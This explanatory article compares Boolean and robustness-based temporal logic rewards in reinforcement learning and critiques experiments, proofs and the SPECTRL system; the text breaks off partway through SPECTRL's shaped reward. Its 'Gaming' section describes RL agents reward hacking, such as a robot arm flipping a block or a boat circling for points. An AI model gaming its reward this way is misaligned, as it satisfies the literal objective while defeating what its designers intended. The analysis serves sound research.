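# Quantitative and Boolean temporal logic rewards in reinforcement learning: what the experiments show

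## What are Boolean and quantitative temporal logic rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's position and remaining fuel) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one complete run, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1.

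Writing a reward function by hand is awkward when a task has several parts. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must reach a target q and then a target p, while keeping some fuel and avoiding an obstacle O. The designer has to balance these parts, add a marker to the state to record whether the robot has visited q, and probably add extra reward for getting closer to the targets. With temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time, the designer instead writes the task as a formula, and a fixed procedure turns the formula into a reward.

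There are two ways to turn a temporal logic formula into a reward. With a Boolean reward, the agent receives a reward only when its trajectory satisfies the formula or completes a step of an automaton built from it. A quantitative reward depends on how well the trajectory satisfies the formula or how badly it fails to. The choice affects how quickly the agent learns and can also affect what it learns to do.

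### From formula to number

Formulas start from atoms, which are basic statements about a single state, such as "reach q" (the robot is close to q) or "avoid O" (the robot is outside O). Operators combine the atoms over time. Ignoring fuel, the robot's task is to eventually reach q, then eventually reach p, and always avoid O. Under Boolean semantics, a trajectory either satisfies such a formula or does not. The simplest Boolean reward is 1 if a trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. If a policy succeeds on 70 out of 100 trajectories, its average reward is 0.7. Without discounting, the policy with the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a trajectory satisfies the formula.

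Quantitative semantics keeps the formula but replaces true and false with numbers. The designer supplies a scoring function for each atom, and the operators become minimum and maximum. The table compares the two kinds of semantics. Most of the rules appear in this form in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016); the rule for "then" follows Jothimurugan and colleagues.

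| Formula | True when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | minus the score of A |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller score |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger score |
| always A | A is true at every step | the lowest score of A at any step |
| eventually A | A is true at some step | the highest score of A at any step |
| A until B | B is true at some step, and A at every step before it | for each step, the smaller of B's score there and A's lowest score before it; then the largest of these |
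| A then B | some split of the trajectory puts a success at A before a success at B | for each split, the smaller of A's score before it and B's score after it; then the largest of these |

"Until" and "then" are easy to mix up. "Avoid p until reach q" forbids the robot from visiting p before q, but "reach q, then p" allows it, as long as the robot returns to p after reaching q.

Robustness is a score that is positive when a trajectory satisfies a formula and negative when it violates it, and its size shows the margin. Li and colleagues give the example of the formula "eventually s is below 10" and a trajectory of two states, 11 and 5. The score for "s is below 10" is 10 minus s, which gives −1 and 5. "Eventually" takes the larger value, so the trajectory scores 5. This definition has hardly changed in ten years. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*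 (2026) still uses the sign to indicate satisfaction and the magnitude to indicate strength.

Minimum and maximum each pick one value and ignore the rest, so the score of a whole trajectory is always the score of one atom at one moment (with its sign flipped if a "not" applies to it). Suppose the robot passes within 0.2 of q, later within 0.4 of p, and never comes nearer to O than 0.3. If "reach" scores 1 minus the distance and "avoid" scores the distance to O, the trajectory scores the smallest of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.3. Passing closer to p would not raise the score, because the distance to O determines it. If the fuel condition is added back, the minimum compares litres with metres, so the choice of units affects the reward.

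The same English sentence can have more than one legitimate quantitative semantics. Jothimurugan and colleagues score the atom "avoid O" by the distance to O, which is zero everywhere inside the obstacle, so a robot that clips the corner gets the same value as one that drives through the middle. Li and colleagues subtract the obstacle's radius from the distance to its center, so their score falls further below zero the deeper the robot goes.

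### Grading among failures and grading among successes

For the simplest task, "eventually reach x", Jothimurugan and colleagues count the atom as true when the agent is within a distance of 1 from x, and score it as 1 minus that distance. "Eventually" takes the maximum score over the trajectory, so only the closest approach counts. The table shows four trajectories and includes two hybrid rewards for comparison.

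| Closest approach to x | Boolean reward | Quantitative reward | Grades failures only | Grades successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The quantitative column differs from the Boolean one in two places. In the bottom rows, both trajectories violate the formula, but the quantitative reward grades the failures, scoring one −0.5 and the other −5. This gives an agent that has never succeeded a reason to prefer a distance of 1.5 to one of 6, and so a direction in which to improve. The quantitative reward also grades successes. Both trajectories in the top rows satisfy the formula, yet one scores 0.9 and the other 0.1. This doesn't help an agent still trying to reach x for the first time, but it changes which behaviour is optimal, since the two trajectories are equally good under the Boolean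 reward and the closer one scores higher under the quantitative reward.

The hybrid columns show that a designer can use either kind of grading without the other. Capping every success at 1 keeps the guidance but removes the preference for closer passes. If some policy succeeds every time, the capped reward has the same best policies as the Boolean one. If no policy can, grading the failures can also change which policies are best, because the reward then depends on how badly the failed trajectories fail. An experiment that compares plain robustness with a plain Boolean reward changes both kinds of grading at once, so either could cause a difference in the results.

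Some quantitative semantics have no zero point separating success from failure. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses scores from 0 to 1, and no single score marks the border. "And", "or", "always" and "eventually" work as before, while "not" becomes 1 minus the value. In the paper's version of the cart-pole task, where a moving cart has to balance a hinged pole, the border differs from atom to atom. The graded atom "balanced" falls from 1 for an upright pole to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians, and its Boolean version is true up to that limit. The graded atom for position is the cart's position divided by the goal position of 2, and its Boolean version is true only within 0.1 of the goal, which corresponds to a graded score of about 0.95.

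When the two atoms are joined with "and", a failure can score higher than a success. A cart at 1.95 with its pole tilted by 0.2 makes both Boolean atoms true but scores 0.04, while a cart stuck at 1.6 with a perfectly upright pole fails but scores 0.8. Robustness with a proper zero point cannot rank a failure above a success in this way.

### Memory and reward machines

A robot halfway between q and p should head for p if it has already been to q, and for q if it has not, so its position alone does not determine where it should go. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next reward (the Markov property), and most temporal formulas break this assumption.

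The usual fix is a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment and records progress. For the robot it needs four states: nothing done yet, visited q, finished, and hit the obstacle. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this idea. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state and possibly some terminal ones. A labelling function translates each step in the environment into events such as "at the office". The machine changes state according to those events and outputs a reward. In the paper's running example, a robot in a small office grid should fetch a coffee and carry it to the office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot picks up a coffee, then moves to its second state, where it outputs 1 when the robot reaches the office. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with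 no reward.

The reward in this example depends only on the robot's current position and the machine state, so an agent that observes both can learn with ordinary methods. For an agent that observes only the position, the reward depends on history. A reward machine can track any pattern that a regular expression can describe, but its memory is finite, so it cannot count visits to a place without an upper bound.

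Reward machines often give Boolean rewards, but they can also give other kinds. *Do It for HER* (2026) treats the automaton of a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces (a standard logic for episodes that end) as a simple reward machine with a binary reward. But Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition lets a machine output a whole reward function in each state, and for a simulated running robot they included a penalty on large forces at every step. A "numeric" reward machine can still have a Boolean reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), the numbers count the boxes still to collect, and the reward in the delivery example is still 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise.

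Computing a robustness reward requires memory, as computing a Boolean reward does, and in a sense requires more. For "always avoid O", the robustness score depends on the closest the robot has come to O so far, which is a real number, while the Boolean score needs only a single bit of memory. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) argue in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that the common workaround of adding past states to the current one becomes intractable when the task runs over a long horizon. A more compact solution is a monitor, an automaton that tracks a formula during an episode and outputs a reward. Some monitors, including those in SPECTRL, the tool of Jothimurugan and colleagues, have numerical registers to hold such values.

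### Sparse rewards and shaping

Boolean rewards are sparse, meaning that most trajectories earn nothing. Early in training the agent acts more or less at random. If random behaviour never completes the task, every trajectory earns 0, and the agent cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Long sequences make this worse, because the agent must complete more subtasks by luck before it receives its first reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw this problem with a simulated cheetah-like robot that earned 1000 for every lap between two points. A standard learning algorithm that was given the reward machine's state but made no other use of the machine ran for 30 million steps, more than three days of computing, and still did no better than a random policy.

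One remedy is reward shaping, the addition of intermediate rewards that speed up learning. Done carelessly it changes the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that is safe. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward r for a move from s to s′ by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

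Potential-based shaping of this kind leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged because the extra terms cancel. In their discounted sum over an episode of T steps, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of terminal states is fixed at zero, this is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can make the best policy under the new reward suboptimal for the original task.

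Safe reward shaping can reward a failure and still favor success, as the coffee robot shows. With γ at 0.9, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials of −0.9 before the robot has the coffee, −1 after it and 0 at the end of the episode. Breaking a decoration ends the episode, so the shaped reward for breaking one is 0.9 before the robot picks up the coffee and 1.0 after. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step therefore collects 0.9. A robot that picks up coffee on its first step and delivers it on its second collects 0 and then 2, which is discounted to 1.8. The difference is 0.9, which is what the delivery was worth before shaping.

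The guarantee covers only which policy is optimal, so shaping may not speed up learning. In the same experiments, shaping helped two of three learning methods on grid worlds and gave no benefit in continuous environments. The guarantee also doesn't apply to everything called reward shaping. Jothimurugan and colleagues count the switch from Boolean to quantitative semantics as a step of reward shaping, but that switch can change the optimal policy because it rewards some successes more than others.

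### What else differs between systems

Published systems that differ in semantics usually differ in other ways too, commonly in memory. An agent that observes an automaton's state can learn "reach q, then p", but one that observes only its own position may be unable to, whichever reward each receives.

Partial credit for subtasks is a feature that a system adds on top of its semantics, whether Boolean or quantitative, though people easily mistake it for part of quantitative semantics. Suppose the task is to reach q and then p, and a robot reaches q exactly but never gets nearer to p than 6. It scores 1 for q and −5 for p, and the rule for "then" takes the smaller, −5. A robot that never gets nearer than 6 to either target also scores −5, so plain robustness gives the first robot no credit for reaching q. With this feature added, even a Boolean automaton could give a reward of 0.5 on arrival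 at q.

Methods also differ in when they give the reward. Li and colleagues score the complete trajectory and give one reward at the end. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors output a reward at every step. Suppose the robot passes within 0.1 of x at step 10 of a 40-step episode. A single reward at the end gives it 0.9. Rewarding the running maximum at every step gives it 0.9 at step 10 and at each of the thirty steps that follow, so an early arrival is worth far more than a late one. Discounting makes Boolean rewards favor speed too, without any quantitative semantics. If the 1 arrives at the moment of success and γ is 0.9, a success at step 10 is worth 0.35 at the start of the episode and a success at step 20 is worth 0.12.

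### Gaming

Gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly. In one example from *Specification gaming*, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. Bad reward shaping can have the same effect. An agent in a boat-racing game received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

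*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) formalises reward hacking with two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the agent optimises. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, no pair of reward functions meets this condition unless one of them is constant. We therefore learn very little about a particular reward from knowing that it could be gamed, and it matters more whether training finds the bad behaviour in practice.

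A temporal logic reward can differ from what the designer wants in two ways. First, the formula may fail to capture the intention. Li and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it picks up and learns to make messes first. If the formula said only "eventually pick up a mess", a Boolean reward would still give full reward to a robot that made the mess itself. Second, the numerical reward may not reflect what the designer meant by the formula. Scoring functions, minimum and maximum, and extra credit for subtasks are all applied after the formula is written, and each can rank trajectories in an order the designer didn't intend. Ordinary failure to learn is a separate problem, because a robot that wanders about and never finds q earns no reward for doing so.

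## Does maximising robustness also maximise the chance of satisfying the formula?

Maximising robustness does not, in general, maximise the chance of satisfying the formula. One policy can have higher average robustness than another and still satisfy the formula less often, because a few trajectories that satisfy it by a wide margin can outweigh several failures. Yet in the earliest experiments, which scored whole trajectories or fixed windows of them, agents trained on robustness satisfied their formulas at least as often as agents trained on satisfaction itself, probably because they learned faster.

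### Training once for each objective

Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same learning algorithm twice on each task, once to maximise satisfaction probability and once to maximise expected robustness, the average robustness of the trajectories a policy produces. The agent was a simulated robot that moved up, down, left or right on a small grid, with some noise in its direction. The tasks were formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes real-valued signals and puts time limits on its operators, as in "eventually, within 20 time units".

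When a formula has time limits, the agent has to remember when it last visited a region as well as whether it did. Jones and colleagues restricted the formulas to "eventually ψ" and "always ψ", where ψ can be checked over a short window of the trajectory. They defined the agent's state as the sequence of the last τ grid cells it had occupied, with τ large enough to check ψ. The robustness of "eventually ψ" is then the maximum of the windows' scores, and the robustness of "always ψ" is the minimum. The Boolean objective replaces each window's score with 1 if the window satisfies ψ and 0 if it doesn't.

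Both runs used Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of the future return for every state and action. They also had the same states, settings and number of episodes, so the comparison isolates the semantics well, though it still changes how failures are graded and how successes are graded at the same time. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison a year later with a different reward. In the table, "P" marks the policy trained on satisfaction probability and "R" the one trained on robustness.

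| Task | Training episodes | Satisfaction, P | Satisfaction, R | Mean robustness, P | Mean robustness, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: reach a blue region within 20 time units, then stay out of blue regions for a while | 300 | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 2015: visit a blue and a green region every 4 time units | 1,200 | 0% | 100% | −0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2016: reach a corner region within 7 time units | 1,700 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.52 | 1.50 |
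| 2016: visit regions A and B every 2 time units | 2,000 | 73.2% | 93.6% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Both objectives worked on the two reaching tasks. In the 2016 task, the robot trained on robustness went deeper into the region, which raised its score but barely changed its success rate. The objectives gave different results when the task required repeated visits, which both papers attribute to robustness scoring some failures higher than others. A robot that almost keeps up the required rhythm of visits gets a higher robustness score than one that wanders about, while the 2015 Boolean objective gives both 0.

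These results come from limited training. As Jones and colleagues point out, a robot trained for long enough on satisfaction probability should satisfy the formula at least as often as any other. But in the task with the 0% result, the probability of a random action at iteration t was 0.9ᵗ, which is below 1% by iteration 50. A robot that had not succeeded by then would hardly explore any further, so it had little chance of succeeding later. The 500 test runs behind each figure also come from a single trained policy, so they don't measure how often training would end the same way.

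The 2016 experiments have a similar weakness. Aksaray and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.95 after every episode, so it was below 0.01 by episode 100, and most of the 2,000 episodes had almost no effect on learning. The convergence theorem they cite requires the learning rates to sum to infinity, but theirs sum to 19. The 73% therefore measures early learning rather than what the Boolean objective can reach.

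The method is now mainly of historical interest. Even a 16-cell grid produced 676 possible three-step histories, and later systems use automata and monitors instead.

### The argument that the most robust policy is also the most reliable

Jones and colleagues also offered a proof that, for formulas of the form "eventually ψ", the policy with the highest expected robustness has the highest satisfaction probability too. They make three assumptions:

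1. Each state of the agent (each list of recent cells) settles whether ψ is true, so no state contains both satisfying and violating trajectories.
2. Robustness has a lower and an upper bound.
3. States deeper inside the satisfying set tend to have higher robustness. More exactly, if one state lies deeper than another, or less far outside, then for every threshold it is at least as likely to score above that threshold.

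Suppose a safe policy always has a robustness of +0.1, while a risky policy scores +1 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 otherwise. The risky policy has an expected robustness of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, seven times that of the safe policy, but it satisfies the formula only 80% of the time, while the safe policy always satisfies it. A robot could face this choice if it can always reach a tiny target region nearby, where its margin can never exceed 0.1, but reaches a large region further away in time on only four attempts out of five.

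None of the three assumptions rules this out. Every state here is clearly inside or outside a region, the scores are bounded, and the deepest state has the highest score. The gap is in the proof. If p is the satisfaction probability, expected robustness splits into two parts:

E[robustness] = p × (average score of successes) + (1 − p) × (average score of failures).

The proof splits expected robustness in this way and differentiates with respect to p. Since successes score above zero and failures below it, the derivative is positive, and Jones and colleagues conclude that any policy with higher expected robustness must have a higher p. This treats the average scores of successes and failures as constants, but changing the policy usually changes them too. In the example, the average score of successes rises from 0.1 to 1 while p falls from 1 to 0.8. The proof would need a fourth assumption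 to exclude this case, for instance that the average score of successes and the average score of failures are each the same for all policies, which few tasks would satisfy.

The example doesn't depend on extreme numbers. If the risky policy's successes scored only 0.3, its expected robustness would be 0.14, still above the safe policy's 0.1. The problem arises because robustness gives some successes higher scores than others. Under a reward that gives every success 1 and grades only the failures, the safe policy would score 1 and the risky one 0.7.

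Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues had already published the split when the proof appeared. In *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013), they used it to study random biochemical systems, and warned that average robustness can be large even when satisfaction is unlikely. In one example, a chemical network settles at either a high or a low level, and the formula requires the high level. About 46% of simulated runs satisfied the formula. Those runs scored 170 on average and the others −240, so the overall average was −53. The system either clearly succeeds or clearly fails, but the overall average alone would suggest that it narrowly misses its target. Bartocci and colleagues therefore look at the satisfaction probability and the two separate averages together.

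Robustness is still useful when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, so the Boolean objective ranks them equally, while expected robustness is highest for the policy that comes closest. A wide margin also protects against noise, so the two objectives will often agree, but when they don't, the designer has to decide which one matters.

*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) argues that a robot with only uncertain estimates of its targets' positions should judge its plans by their probability of success. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines probability with robustness by letting the designer set a minimum margin δ and maximising the probability of reaching it. The paper's margin measures robustness in time, but the same rule works for ordinary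 robustness. With δ at 0.05, the safe policy reaches the margin 100% of the time and the risky policy 80%, so the rule chooses the safe policy. With δ at 0.5, the safe policy never reaches the margin, so the rule chooses the risky one. Exceeding δ adds nothing to the objective, so large margins in some runs cannot offset failures in others.

### Replacing a maximum with a sum

Standard Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, one for each step, but the robustness of "eventually ψ" is a maximum over windows. Jones and colleagues had modified the algorithm to fit. Aksaray and colleagues modified the objective, using the log-sum-exp approximation:

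max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)).

The exponential makes the largest term dominate the sum, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. The approximation is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. A large β makes the approximation accurate but also makes the rewards enormous, which slows learning.

That small excess changes what the Boolean objective rewards. Suppose an episode has 40 steps, β is 10, and a step counts as 1 if it satisfies ψ and 0 if it does not. True Boolean semantics gives the same score whether one step satisfies ψ or all forty do, but the approximation gives about 1.00 for one step and 1.37 for forty. The objective therefore rewards satisfying ψ for longer, even though the formula only requires that ψ hold eventually.

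The effect on the trained robot is much larger, because the reward that Aksaray and colleagues gave it leaves out the logarithm. The reward at each step is e^(βx), so forty satisfying steps give about 40 times as much reward as one. Leaving out the logarithm can change which policy is best. The paper argues that it should not, because the logarithm always increases, but this only guarantees the same ranking for single trajectories, not for averages over random ones. Consider a policy that always satisfies ψ for exactly one step, and another that satisfies it for all forty steps with probability 0.1 and otherwise never. With the logarithm, they average about 1.00 and 0.47. Without it, they average about 22,000 and 88,000, so the "Boolean" reward is higher for a policy that fails nine times out of ten. The paper's bound on the loss of satisfaction probability, which would be at most 0.37 here,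 holds for the version with the logarithm and not for the reward the robot was trained on.

For "always ψ" the reward at each step is −e^(−βx), so in the repeated-visits task the Boolean learner loses about 1 for each window that violates ψ and almost nothing for the rest. A trajectory that misses one window therefore scores better than one that misses ten. Aksaray and colleagues' statement that their probability objective gives no partial credit is true only within a single window. Partial credit across windows may partly explain why their Boolean learner reached 73% on a task similar to the one where the 2015 learner reached 0%, although the grids and the noise also differed.

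Second, the robustness learner maximised an exponential reward rather than expected robustness itself, and the exponential penalises bad violations very heavily. With a single window and β at 10, the safe policy from the earlier example would average −0.4 and the risky policy −30, so the safe policy now scores higher. For "eventually ψ" the exponential has the opposite effect and increases the risky policy's advantage, with averages of about 17,600 for the risky policy and 2.7 for the safe one. The 93.6% is therefore evidence for a reward that penalises violations severely, and weaker evidence about expected robustness.

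### TLTL

Q-learning with a table needs a finite number of states and actions, which most robots don't have. Li and colleagues extended the idea to continuous movement with truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), the language behind most of the scoring rules in the previous section. Unlike STL, TLTL doesn't require time limits, so a designer who wants a robot to put a drink in the fridge doesn't have to guess how long opening the door should take.

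The learning algorithm receives a single reward at the end of each episode. It samples a batch of trajectories, gives more weight to those with higher robustness, and moves the policy towards them. The policy has separate parameters for each time step, so it can learn to visit places in order without recording where it has been.

Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with three joints. In the first task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal, stay there and avoid two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, never return to any of them, and avoid three obstacles. They compared the robustness reward with two hand-written rewards. One was discrete, and in the first task gave 5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The other was continuous and depended on the distances to goals and obstacles, with weights they tuned by grid search.

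On the first task, the tuned continuous reward did about as well as the robustness reward. On the second, the robustness reward did much better, and the discrete reward failed to produce a useful policy. A real Baxter robot trained with the robustness reward placed a piece of bread in a toaster in all ten test trials. With a hand-written reward, it never learned when to open the gripper.

No agent in the study trained on a Boolean reward for the formula, so these results don't show that quantitative semantics work better than Boolean ones. The discrete reward describes the task differently, with its own values for each event. The learning curves plot every agent's TLTL robustness, which only one agent was trained to maximise. The toaster result is stronger evidence because it counts successes, though it involves only one task and one rival reward. The study does show that a formula can replace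 a good deal of manual tuning. The SPECTRL and DiRL experiments later used TLTL as a baseline.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses the trajectory so far to compute an interval that must contain the final robustness, so an agent can get feedback before the episode ends.

### How the minimum masks improvement

Because the minimum counts only the worst part of a task, it can hide progress. Suppose a robot has to visit both q and p, and scores −1 on each. If it improves to −0.2 on q, its overall score stays at −1.

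Li and colleagues saw this partly as an advantage, because it concentrates learning on the current bottleneck. They also warned that an agent may focus entirely on one part of the formula if the parts' scores have different scales. The toaster robot's gripper position ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled it manually to match the other scores.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call the masking effect "shadowing" and asked whether a better rule for "and" exists. They proved that no rule can have all three of these properties:

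- It is sound, meaning that the sign of the score shows whether the formula is satisfied.
- It gives a score of x when every part scores x.
- It is smooth everywhere, which helps methods that follow gradients.

To prove this, suppose one part scores 0 and the other is positive. The total must change sign when that part does, so by continuity it must be 0, however much the other part improves. Starting from the point where both parts are 0, the total therefore doesn't change when only one part rises. A smooth function would then also be flat at that point when both parts rise together, but the second property requires the total to rise with them.

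Their own rule is smooth except at a few points. It takes a weighted average that gives the worst score full weight and gives better scores less weight the further they are from the worst. In the example with q and p, with their experimental setting, raising one score from −1 to about −0.6 lifts the total from −1 to −0.92, but raising it further to +2 brings the total back to almost −1. They show that any rule with all the properties they wanted must have some such reversal. The rule encourages the robot to improve its subtasks together, but it sometimes lowers the reward when one of them improves.

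The experiment tested this with a simulated robot that had to visit two nearby circles at least once every 4 seconds while using little energy. It compared three rules over 25 runs each, at three levels of guidance from a controller that steered the robot's exploration. The third rule, arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, takes a geometric mean when all parts are positive and an arithmetic mean otherwise. The table shows how many runs found a workable solution.

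| Rule for "and" | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New weighted average | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, the new rule satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum. Without guidance, it succeeded less often than the minimum, so removing the masking made learning faster but not more reliable. AGM did worst throughout. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AGM rewards improvement in one part too much, which draws the robot towards a route it is too slow to complete. The comparison did not include a Boolean reward.

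### Later tests of averaged robustness

In later comparisons, the choice of rule affected the results, but the best rule varied. Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, used general-purpose optimisers instead of reinforcement learning to tune the movements of a simulated robot arm that had to visit three regions at set times. With Bayesian optimisation, 13% of attempts satisfied the formula under the minimum, 20% under AGM, 27% under the rule of Varnai and Dimarogonas, and 30% under a smooth and sound approximation of the minimum. With a second optimiser, fewer than 7% of attempts satisfied the formula under any rule.

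Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, went further and gave up soundness. Their rule, SSS, averages the scores and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the best and the worst, so it can be positive even when one part of the formula is false. They argue that this is acceptable in a reward because an agent can learn good behaviour even from a formula too strict to satisfy, where every score is negative anyway.

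The researchers trained simulated robots to move forward without falling, using five rules, and ran each trained controller 100 times. The table gives the mean distance covered for three of the rules and, in brackets, the number of runs that met the safety condition. HalfCheetah had no safety condition.

| Robot | Minimum | AGM | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 406 | 542 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 12.7 (0) | 17.3 (100) |
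| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 40.0 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.1 (0) | 18.7 (100) |
| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.8 (100) | 7.2 (99) |
| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 18.4 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

Every robot travelled farthest when trained with SSS. AGM beat the minimum on some robots but failed completely on Walker, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gains. The formulas require a certain speed at some point within a short window and a safe posture throughout, but they don't measure distance. For these robots, a higher robustness score was a poor guide to how well they walked. Walker had a higher average robustness when trained with the minimum (0.71) than with SSS (0.59), yet covered less than half the distance. With the log-sum-exp rule, Ant met its safety condition in all 100 runs but moved only 0.3 metres.

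*Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) extends AGM to a logic for tasks with explicit time windows. On one task, a motion planner, which searches for a path instead of learning a policy, found paths for a wheeled robot when it used AGM but none when it used the minimum. For reinforcement learning, Ahmad uses robustness as the potential in potential-based shaping, so it guides the agent without changing which policy is optimal. In a lunar landing simulation, shaping combined with a second, previously trained policy learned faster than either the standard algorithm or shaping alone.

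## What did the SPECTRL experiments compare?

The SPECTRL experiments compared agents that differed in memory and reward. One agent remembered its progress and earned credit for partial progress, while the others lacked one or both of these features. None of the agents learned from a plain Boolean reward, so the results can't show whether quantitative semantics help.

Jothimurugan and colleagues presented SPECTRL, short for "specifying tasks for reinforcement learning", at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. The user writes a task in a small formal language. SPECTRL turns the task into a monitor and a reward, then trains a policy.

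### The language

A SPECTRL task combines four constructs:

- **achieve b**: reach a state where b is true.
- **φ ensuring b**: carry out task φ while b stays true at every step.
- **φ₁; φ₂**: carry out φ₁, then φ₂.
- **φ₁ or φ₂**: carry out either task.

Here b is an atom, or several atoms joined with "and" or "or". The robot that must visit q and then p gets the task "achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)".

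The language has no time limits, so it cannot directly express a task such as "visit A and B every 4 time units", the kind on which the Boolean objective did worst in the early Q-learning experiments. Its advantage is that the monitor can stay in a state or move on from it but can never go back, which makes it possible to measure how far a run has progressed through a task. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), which introduced DiRL, uses the same language.

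### The monitor and its registers

For the robot's task, the monitor has four states and four registers. Register x₃ holds the robot's smallest distance to O so far, and x₄ holds its lowest fuel level so far. The other two record how well the robot reached each target.

| Monitor state | Meaning | Condition for moving on | Register set on moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | has not reached q | robot is within 1 of q | x₁ = 1 − distance to q |
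| q₂ | has reached q | x₁, x₃ and x₄ are all positive | none |
| q₃ | has passed the check on the constraints | robot is within 1 of p | x₂ = 1 − distance to p |
| q₄ | has finished | none | none |

The monitor can move on when a condition is met, but it doesn't have to. At each step the policy chooses both a movement for the robot and a transition for the monitor. Suppose the robot is 0.9 from q. If the policy moves the monitor on immediately, x₁ is fixed at 0.1 for the rest of the run. If it waits until the robot is 0.2 from q, x₁ will be 0.8, but waiting takes time. In a task with "or", the policy also chooses which branch to follow.

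This differs from the ordinary quantitative score for "then", which is calculated after the run by splitting the complete trajectory at the point that gives the highest score. A SPECTRL policy has to choose when to split during the run, so it gets the same score only if it chooses well.

A run that ends in q₄ receives the smallest of the four registers as its final reward. If the robot came within 0.5 of q and 0.6 of p, never got closer to O than 0.7 and always had at least 2 units of fuel, the registers hold 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 2, so the reward is 0.4. A run that ends in any other state receives −∞.

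Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when some choice of monitor transitions gives it a positive final reward. A run can therefore reach the last monitor state and still fail. The transition from q₃ to q₄ requires only that the robot is at p, so a robot that drives through the obstacle on its way from q to p still ends in q₄. But x₃ has fallen to 0 by then, so the run's final reward is at most 0.

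### The shaped reward

The −∞ makes this reward very hard to learn from. All unfinished runs look equally bad, and a policy with any chance of leaving the task unfinished has an average reward of −∞. SPECTRL therefore replaces the −∞ with a finite score that gives partial credit:

shaped reward = closeness + 2C_u × (d − D) + C_l.

Runs that end in a final monitor state keep their original score. For the others, the terms are as follows:

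- Closeness measures how nearly the run made its next monitor transition. It is the highest score that the condition for any onward transition reached while the monitor was in its last state.
- d is the depth of that last state, meaning the number of transitions on the longest path to it from the start.
- D is the greatest depth of any state in the monitor.
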